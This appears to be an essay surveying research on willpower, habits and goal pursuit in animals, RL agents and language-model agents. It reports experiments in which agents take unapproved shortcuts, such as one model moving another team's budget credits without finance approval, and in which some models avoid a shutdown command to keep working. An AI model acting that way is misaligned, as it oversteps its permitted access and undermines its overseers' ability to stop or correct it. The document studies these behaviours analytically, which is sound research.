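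They also simulated an agent crossing a grid of 8 by 12 squares to reach food behind a fence, while a light that it associates with food shines somewhere else. If the light has a small influence, the agent still takes nearly the best route. As the influence grows, the agent detours to the light from more starting points, until it goes there first from almost anywhere. Similarly, a person who sets out for work may end up in a bakery on the way. The simulation leaves out learning and has the agent take the best available route to the light, though real animals may head straight for it. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found that dogs ran around a fence to get food when he released them far from the food, but ran straight at the fence when he released them close to it.

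Köhler's dogs choose well at a distance and badly up close, as hyperbolic discounters would. Dayan and colleagues think competition between the two systems may explain many choices that look short-sighted. They don't claim it explains all hyperbolic discounting, because people also discount this way when they answer abstract questions with nothing nearby to approach.

People make similar mistakes in the laboratory. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* describes tasks in which people must respond to some signals and hold still for others. When a signal predicts a reward, they sometimes respond even though they should hold still.

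### Choosing between a plan and a habit

An agent with both a planner and a store of cached values needs a way to decide which to follow when they disagree. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain. Planning makes good use of experience, because one new fact can immediately change the value of every action that depends on it. But working through a long sequence of steps is difficult, and Daw and colleagues assume that errors build up at each step. A cached value takes more experience to become accurate, but an agent can look it up without calculation.

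In the simulation of the rat experiments, planning is more certain early in training. Later, the cached value becomes more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while planning remains more certain for going to the food tray, which is one step away. The experiments show much the same pattern, though the evidence about the food tray is weaker. If rats can press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, they stay sensitive to changes in the food even after a lot of training. The simulation's explanation is that the rats' experience is spread more thinly over the different actions.

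Suppose our agent has just learned that the chests are empty. Its planner estimates the key's value at 0, with an uncertainty of 0.01, and its cache stores a value of 0.9, with an uncertainty of 0.02. The agent uses the planner's estimate, which is less uncertain, and leaves the key alone. This looks like resistance, since the cached value is a stored motive that would have made the agent fetch the key, and something stops the agent from acting on it.

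But if the planner's uncertainty were 0.03, the agent would use the cached value and fetch a useless key. Arbitration like this favours the more certain estimate, even when acting on it doesn't serve the agent's ends, so a well-trained rat can end up working for food it no longer wants. The dieter's conflict is different, because she has two desires and knows what each would lead to. The planner and the cache estimate how well an action serves the same end, and one of them is out of date, so choosing between them is more a matter of deciding which estimate to trust.

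Still, arbitration can do some of what people credit to willpower. Dayan and colleagues suggest that when effortful planning overrides a simpler system, this could be seen as "a sort of top-down quashing", which they compare to Ainslie's idea of the will. An animal would also benefit from reducing the weight ω when its fixed responses lose it rewards. An agent could lack these capacities even if it wanted the end and knew the means, as the resistance account says. But they require only a comparison of how reliable each system has been, and no special source of motivation.

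The balance might also change without anything monitoring it. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* simulates what happens when a cue that predicts food appears while an animal is performing an action it has learned to do for food. The cue tends to increase the action if the animal has had more training in it, but helps less or interferes if the animal has had more experience of the cue. In the simulation, the cue strengthens both the trained action and the tendency learned from the cue, and the two compete, so an animal might look more self-controlled just because it has had more practice at the task.

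### An agent that collected too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment on the goals that artificial agents learn. The agent played a maze game in which it was rewarded only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, but the test reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were useless.

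The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, wasting time on keys that it would never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. It did open the chests, although summaries sometimes say that it ignored them.

Training might produce this because, when there are plenty of chests, every key can open one, so an agent that always wants another key does about as well as one that counts the chests first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze to compare an agent rewarded only for chests with one rewarded for keys as well. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two rewards favour similar behaviour. They clearly favour different behaviour only when there are more keys than chests. Langosco and colleagues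 add that keys give more frequent feedback than chests, which may make it easier for an agent to learn to pursue them.

This looks like a cached value that is no longer useful. If so, the agent couldn't correct it during the test, because it had finished learning. But Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the value the agent placed on keys, and another of their experiments shows why we shouldn't guess it from behaviour. Their agents had two parts, a "critic" that estimates values and an "actor" that chooses actions and learns from the critic. In a game where a coin had always been next to a wall at the right-hand end, the critic gave the highest values to being at the wall, whether or not the coin was there. Yet when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to go right, which was a different goal from the critic's.

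We also can't tell from the keys alone whether the agent's self-control failed. It may have valued keys for their own sake and pursued them competently, in which case it did nothing wrong by its own standards. Or it may have valued only opened chests, and collected keys out of habit even when it had some representation that they were useless. Only the second case would resemble weakness of will. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know what information the agent had about the chests and whether it used that information for anything else.

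Varied training helps with either problem. In the coin game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Thorstad expects mistakes like these to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in more varied conditions. He notes that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests, which is a good reason not to expect this particular mistake from a language model. But the dieter can also explain why eating the cake is a mistake. If cached values and knowledge are separate, an agent could explain the mistake with the keys and still make it.

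### Will trained agents be weak-willed?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests that we might think of willpower as a struggle between a planning part of the mind and older instincts. Evolution first gave animals simple behaviours, such as growing towards the light, and only later gave them drives that they could plan to satisfy. An AI in training might similarly first learn reflexes that are good enough for the task, then develop a planner on top of them.

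At first the planner would be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to rely mainly on the reflexes. With enough training, it should learn to rely more on the planner. But real systems might not get enough training in every situation, and in some of them the reflexes would still override the planner. Alexander thinks we will probably get the single-minded AIs of many risk stories eventually, but might get weak-willed ones first.

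The rats seem to develop in the opposite direction, planning at first and relying on habit after a lot of practice. This may be because they already have a planner when the experiment begins, whereas Alexander's system has to build one, so both accounts could be right about different stages. But Daw and colleagues' theory suggests that even a system with a good planner would keep its habits, since looking up a value takes less computation than working it out. Those habits would tend to control the actions the system had practised most.

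Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed in 2022, holds that reward strengthens whatever processes in the learner led to it. These processes become "shards", each of which influences decisions in situations like the ones that formed it. A child who has often enjoyed juice in the kitchen develops a shard that favours getting juice when she is in the kitchen or sees a carton. As she learns to plan, her shards use this ability and favour plans that lead to what they value. On this view, neither planning nor the shards are the real self, so there is no separate planner that instincts could override.

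Shard theory still leaves room for self-control. At home, someone may be influenced mostly by shards that favor her health, and plan a route through the supermarket that avoids the sweets. If she were near the sweets, a different shard would have more influence. She needs foresight to choose the route, but she never acts against the strongest influence on her. This is close to Haas's view that people control which desire wins and then act on it. On this account, whether an agent pursues a convergent means may also depend on where it is when it decides.

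A small example is a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in an area at the top right. In 2023, Turner and several others put the cheese elsewhere and found that the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was to its path. They also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing them.

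So training can give one network two competing attractions whose relative strength depends on the situation, as shard theory would lead us to expect. But this doesn't establish that the network was weak-willed, because nobody found that it judged the cheese to be better and went to the corner anyway. It may have followed the stronger attraction each time, and a maze with one piece of cheese requires few choices between a means and an end.

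*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides better evidence about planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. "Model-free" means that programmers gave the network no explicit model of its environment and no procedure for searching through future moves. It learned from reward by playing.

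The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers could predict fairly well whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend its paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some cases it started with an appealing route, dropped it because it was blocked, and formed a longer one. Köhler's dogs failed to do this when they were close to the food. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the network's plans improved.

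The plans also affected what the network did. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity to represent the long route as the plan. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Similar changes to the network's activity in random directions worked in about a third of cases or fewer.

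This counts against the idea that a network trained only by reward must be a bundle of reflexes. It fits part of Alexander's story, since the network began to benefit from extra computing time at roughly the stage of training when its plans became readable. But Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in all three layers of the network, rather than a separate planner on top of older instincts. The network's architecture was also well suited to puzzles on a grid, and they say it is still an open question whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

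The researchers also didn't test for temptation. In Sokoban, only solving the puzzle is worth anything, so the network had little chance to learn values that could compete with its plan. Some of the changes to the box routes failed, possibly because another tendency overruled the plan or because the researchers hadn't changed the plan completely. Someone could test for weakness of will by training a similar network in a maze with keys and chests, making the keys useless, and looking for levels where the network plans to go straight to the chest but fetches the key anyway.

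## How language-model agents behave when goals compete

Researchers can ask a language model what would best serve a goal and then see whether the model does it. This is harder to do with a network that only pushes boxes. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a trading account. It reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, which together make up its context, and writes its next action. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the context. In most of these experiments, the agent's end is the goal its instructions set, though one could also say that its end is to follow instructions and that the assigned goal is a means to that.

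### What would tell the accounts apart

If transfer is enough, an agent should pursue a means more often when its instructions give the end more weight, or when the means does more to achieve the end. It should give up the means when an incompatible option is worth more to it. Only the strength of its ends and its understanding of what helps achieve them should matter.

The resistance account predicts that some agents will correctly state which means is best by their own standards and still abandon it when they have a competing desire. It also predicts that training in persistence will help an agent pursue any end, whereas a stronger desire for profit would help it keep making money but not keep emissions down.

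A lapse can have other causes, however. The instructions may be unclear, or the model may treat the situation as a test, or as a story in which it plays the part that seems to fit. Instructions at the start of a long context may also lose their influence, which can look like weak resolve.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on seven tasks of the kind an office might give a remote assistant. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke a rule. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running after its team's budget ran short. It could reduce usage and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

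The researchers wrote eight versions of each task and ran every model three times on each, for 210 runs per version. A program then checked the files to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. The counts below are calculated from their reported rates, which include two cases they decided by reading the record.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 4 |
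| The same, but someone is monitoring the agent | 6 |
| The same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Rules allow the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure can't succeed | 37 |

These results fit the strength rule well. When the official procedure worked, agents completed the task in 98.9% of runs, so the shortcut could hardly raise their chance of success. They took the shortcut about nine times as often when it was the only way to succeed. When the rules allowed it, they took it 17 times if it helped and once if it didn't, which suggests they had little tendency to take it for its own sake.

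The transfer account can explain why raising the stakes made no difference. By the strength rule, higher stakes add little motivation to use a means that hardly raises the chance of success. Suppose an agent wants to finish the task with a strength of 4 and has an aversion of 5 to breaking rules. If the shortcut raises its chance of success by 0.01, the motivation to take it is 0.04. Multiplying the stakes by ten raises this only to 0.4, so the agent still follows the rules. If the shortcut raised the chance by 0.9, the same change would raise the motivation from 3.6 to 36, and the agent would break the rules. To test the effect of the stakes, the researchers would have needed a version with critical stakes and a blocked official procedure, and they didn't include one.

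Even when the official procedure was blocked, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, usually leaving the task unfinished. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that the team was still short of credits, then stopped. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

As with the bank clerk and the open safe, it isn't obvious which of these agents gave in to temptation. If GPT-5.5's goal was to keep the service running, it gave up that goal because of a rule, but if its goal was to follow the rules, it kept to that goal despite the pull of the unfinished task. On either reading, we can't tell from the result alone whether the stronger desire won or something in the model held the weaker one in place.

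Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of the 86 positive cases, with a model's assistance, and confirmed 83 as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of those the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the rule, or a document that stated its limits, before breaking it, although opening a document doesn't guarantee understanding it. Some agents acknowledged the rule and then argued that a later audit, or the chance to reverse the transfer, made breaking it acceptable. They are more like Holton's smoker at the party, whose judgment changes along with her desire, than like someone who smokes while still thinking she shouldn't.

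Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding the agent of the rule reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving it an approved way to report that it was stuck. The reporting route gave the agent a better option, which is the remedy that follows from the transfer account. A reminder adds little information for an agent that has already read the rule, so it may have worked by directing attention, as Watzl might expect. Eighteen runs per condition are too few to support stronger conclusions.

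Role-play and suspicion of a test seem to be smaller problems here than in many experiments. The researchers put the temptation in files and logs instead of stating it in the instructions, and they avoided dramatic threats. They found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in 10 of those it didn't take the shortcut. But a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

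### Models that kept running

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they told the model that running the command again would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

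The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to comply even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

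A team at Google DeepMind then found that some of the remaining cases were probably due to confusion. When the team told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to the next problem, the models stopped avoiding it altogether. They also stopped avoiding it when the team explained that the shutdown would wipe them out so that a more capable system could replace them, which should have made an agent with a survival drive try harder to avoid it.

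Most of this fits the transfer account. The models had a list of problems to finish, and shutdown would have prevented that, so they had the same reason to keep running as Omohundro's chess robot. As the instructions gave more weight to allowing the shutdown, the models allowed it more often. Grok 4, however, usually kept going even when instructed to allow it. It may have ranked the maths above that instruction, or it may have recognised that it should stop and carried on regardless. Only the second possibility would support the resistance account. To tell which occurred, someone would have to ask the model which instruction took priority and compare its answer with what it did.

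Thorstad adds that this was only one task, that nobody would have been seriously harmed, and that most of the trouble came from one of the thirteen models. He thinks the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against a widespread tendency to avoid shutdown.

### Instrumental answers during training

If reinforcement learning gives a model firmer ends, more training might produce more convergent behaviour. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* applies the test to one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen points in its training. The model's developers first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions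 to maths problems.

| Stage of training | Share of 76 answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25% |
| After pairs of answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17% |
| Final release | 12% |

The rate rose at first, then fell to less than half its starting value. The fall from the first stage to the last was statistically significant, although the paper reports the p-value for the main test as 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the body. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22% between the same two stages, with no measurements in between.

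The exact rates depend on which model is judging. Two models scored every answer and agreed about 69% of the time on average, but only 55% at the peak, which is not much better than chance. The cap of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer could also have affected the trend. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have run out of space before proposing anything.

Role-play is a bigger concern in this test than in the office tasks. One prompt puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt and asks for its plans, including steps that people may not immediately notice. A model that proposes something underhand may just be following the prompt's suggestion. The researchers sorted the prompts by tone and found that tone didn't explain the rise and fall, but this doesn't show whether the model would carry out any of the plans it described.

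The results count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour, but they don't favour either account of motivation. Training on maths could make a model pursue the right answer more strongly, even though money and survival would be no more useful for finding it.

### Stating the best choice and making another

A more direct test compares what a model has worked out with what it then does. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) did this with a game in which the model chooses among several buttons for fifty rounds and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Each button has a different average payoff, which the model can learn only by pressing it.

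Suppose the red button has given reasonably good rewards and the agent has never pressed the orange one. Pressing red is a fairly safe way to get a reward now, while pressing orange may give a smaller reward but could reveal a better button for the remaining rounds. A standard method for making this choice, called UCB, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has pressed it. The agent then presses the button with the highest score.

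The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations picked out the right button 87% of the time. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.)

This is close to what the resistance account predicts. The agent had worked out the best means to its end and then took a familiar reward instead. It also neglected to gather information, which is a convergent means because it is useful for almost any goal. In games with ten buttons, the 27B model tried about 65% of them on average, and with twenty buttons only 45%.

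But the model may never have treated its calculation as a reason to press anything. Similarly, a student might work through a formula because the exam asks for it and then circle the answer that looked right at the start. The student failed to connect the formula with his answer, though nothing tempted him away from it. As with Smith's "suitable relation", an agent can have everything it needs to choose well and fail to combine it.

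Smaller models had another problem that doesn't look much like temptation. When the researchers filled the context with repetitions of one action, the 2B version of Gemma 2 chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even if its reward was low. The 27B version did so 14% of the time. The smaller model seems to have been copying the earlier actions, which is a kind of pull, but not towards a reward.

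It also matters whether a model could have done better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses small subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then checks whether the model uses those abilities in a larger task. It reports that most models fell short in some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. This fits the button game and makes lack of skill a less likely explanation. But the resistance account requires a competing desire as well as a shortfall, and a model that stops looking for information may have nothing it would rather do, like the depressed person who doesn't phone her friends.

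### Holding to a goal under pressure

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents under lasting pressure to pursue a competing goal. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profits, while emails and other messages urged it to care about the environment instead. It couldn't do both because the profitable shares and the low-emission shares were different. The researchers measured drift on a scale from 0, if all the money was in shares that suited the assigned goal, to 1, if none of it was.

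In the original version of the experiment, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) tested four earlier models, and all of them drifted to some degree. In the later version, the older GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift over thirty rounds.

In the original version, drift depended heavily on how firmly the instructions stated the goal. With a plain statement of the profit goal, the models' final drift scores, which measured the fall in goal-directed investment compared with a run without pressure, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely reduced the drift in every model. The transfer account predicts this if stronger wording makes for a stronger end. The stronger wording may also have removed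 an ambiguity, because a fund manager told only that the goal is profit might reasonably think that the views of the fund's investors still count.

An agent can also appear committed to a goal when it is only copying its earlier actions. If it bought profitable shares in the first ten rounds, its context contains ten examples of doing so, and it can stay on course by copying them. A test that separates copying from commitment has to require the agent to change its behavior. Arike and colleagues therefore told agents whose goal was to reduce emissions to make money first, as a means to that goal, and to switch to low-emission shares once the fund reached a certain value.

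GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64 rounds, when its context was over 90,000 tokens long. The models were generally worse at selling shares they held than at buying the right new ones. Making money had become a bit like lever-pressing for an overtrained rat, which keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food.

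Distance from the original instructions doesn't by itself explain why the agents drifted. When the researchers replaced the money-making rounds with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was mostly much lower. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text. This time drift increased with the number of rounds, as if the agents had learned from the context that their job was to reply with nonsense. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant.

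At the end of each run in the hardest setting, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. An agent that names the wrong goal has either acquired a different goal or lost track of the one it had. This isn't weakness of will, and more willpower would only help the agent pursue the wrong goal.

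### Knowing the goal and not returning to it

The strongest evidence for the resistance account comes from agents that still seem to retain information about the goal. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the fund for thirty rounds, and it drifted from the goal. They then had a newer model run the fund for ten more rounds, with the original instructions and the full record of GPT-4o mini's actions.

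Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal in their own runs, but they mostly continued the drift. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 rounds and kept pursuing it for ten more after it should have switched. Most of the newer models that then took over recognised which goal now applied and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten rounds.

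Unclear instructions explain part of this. GPT-5 mini failed to recover fully when the researchers left out an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including money already in shares, but succeeded when they included it. It probably failed because the instructions didn't make clear that it should sell the shares, not because it lacked resolve. The clearer instruction made little difference for most of the other models, so their failures need another explanation.

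The models that drifted might have given the instructions too little weight. The researchers tested this by giving models a system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start) and then a user message asking for the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, but it was one of the models that drifted most after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The Gemini models usually followed the user, yet in another test they switched goals reliably when the researchers rewrote the system prompt partway through a run.

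This is a problem for the simplest transfer account. If Qwen3-235B puts the assigned goal above a direct request to abandon it, the goal seems to be a fairly strong end. The model should then also keep pursuing it after seeing a record of someone else's bad investments, which contains no request. Something other than how the model ranks its goals must be affecting what it does.

The record may have pulled the model towards repeating what was in it, without making those actions seem any more worthwhile, so the behaviour need not reflect a lack of self-control. In that case, the model is more like Dayan's pigeon, which pecks at the light and loses its food, than the dieter, who would enjoy the cake. Both the pigeon and the model could still benefit from something that stopped the automatic response. If that counts as resistance, some language-model agents seem to need more of it, but if resistance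 has to be against a desire, the experiment doesn't show that they had one to resist.

### Would persistence carry over to other goals?

A general capacity to hold to an end should show up in more than one setting. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in an emergency room. The instructions were to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pushed the agents to treat the most seriously ill first.

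Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning drifted under ordinary pressure in the hospital setting but not in the investment fund. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, however, it recovered well in the hospital but struggled with the fund. Gemini 2.5 Flash also recovered better in the hospital than with the fund when it inherited drift caused by pressure alone. A model's record in one setting was therefore a fairly poor guide to its record in the other.

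This is weak evidence against a single capacity that works equally well for any end. Ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, so a model might need less of the same capacity to do it. The models may also have had views about the goals. Some may have found it harder to put insurance ahead of a dying patient than to put profit ahead of emissions, and a transfer account can explain that by the strength of the competing desire. GPT-5.1 did well after taking over in both settings, which could reflect a general capacity or just a more capable model.

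Training would be a better test. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the button game. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points. It tried 50% of the buttons with ordinary training and 70% when training included a bonus of 1 for each new button.

The bonus made exploring more rewarding, so the transfer account would predict this result. It doesn't show that the model got better at holding out for a later reward in general. The researchers also trained a model to play noughts and crosses, and it improved greatly, but they trained it separately for that game. They had measured the gap between calculating and acting in the largest model, which they didn't train this way.

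Researchers could test the resistance account's prediction by training an agent to return to a profit goal after various distractions, then testing it on emissions or the hospital queue without further training. They would have to ask it for the best action before each choice, to separate better persistence from better understanding. They would also need a second agent trained for just as long to make profits without distractions. If the first agent did better than the second in the hospital as well as in the fund, that would be good evidence for a capacity that isn't part of wanting any particular end.

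### Wrong goals and scattered errors

The convergence thesis predicts consistent behaviour, because an agent that pursues an end should keep choosing whatever serves it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the mistakes of language models look like this. They split a model's error into bias, meaning how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, meaning how much its results differ from one attempt to the next:

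error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent should score 10 on a task but scores 6 on average. Its bias is 4, which contributes 4², or 16, to the error. If its scores have a variance of 9, the total error is 25, and 36% of it (9/25) comes from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". An agent that always made the same mistake would have an incoherence of 0.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least thirty attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones but more inconsistent, so the pattern wasn't only because hard questions take longer.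 A model may still reason for longer on attempts where it happens to be more uncertain, in which case the length itself doesn't cause the inconsistency.

Making a model larger didn't reliably make it more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

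Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be somewhat reassuring about convergence, since many convergent means take a long time to produce benefits. An agent with a 2% chance of going off course at each step, and no way to recover, would complete a fifty-step plan only about 36% of the time. But the researchers measure the share of error that is random, which can rise while total error falls. A very capable system might fail rarely and at random, and still be good at acquiring resources. The tasks also had definite right answers, and the researchers think training rewarded something close enough to what people wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, that mismatch will account for most of the error as models become more capable.

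Inconsistency is different from weakness of will. A dieter who eats cake every evening is consistent, so her failure would count as bias. An agent with no competing desires could still be very inconsistent if it often lost its place in a long calculation. These results therefore give only limited support to Alexander's prediction that weak-willed AIs may come first, because he had in mind reflexes that override a planner, and reflexes can be quite regular.

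The two problems may still have a common remedy. An agent that regularly compared what it was doing with its goal could recover from a random slip, a bad example in its context or a passing temptation. The researchers found that averaging several answers to a question makes a model more consistent, with variance falling in proportion to the number of answers. But averaging can't undo a sale, so an agent that has already sold the wrong shares has to notice the mistake and buy them back.
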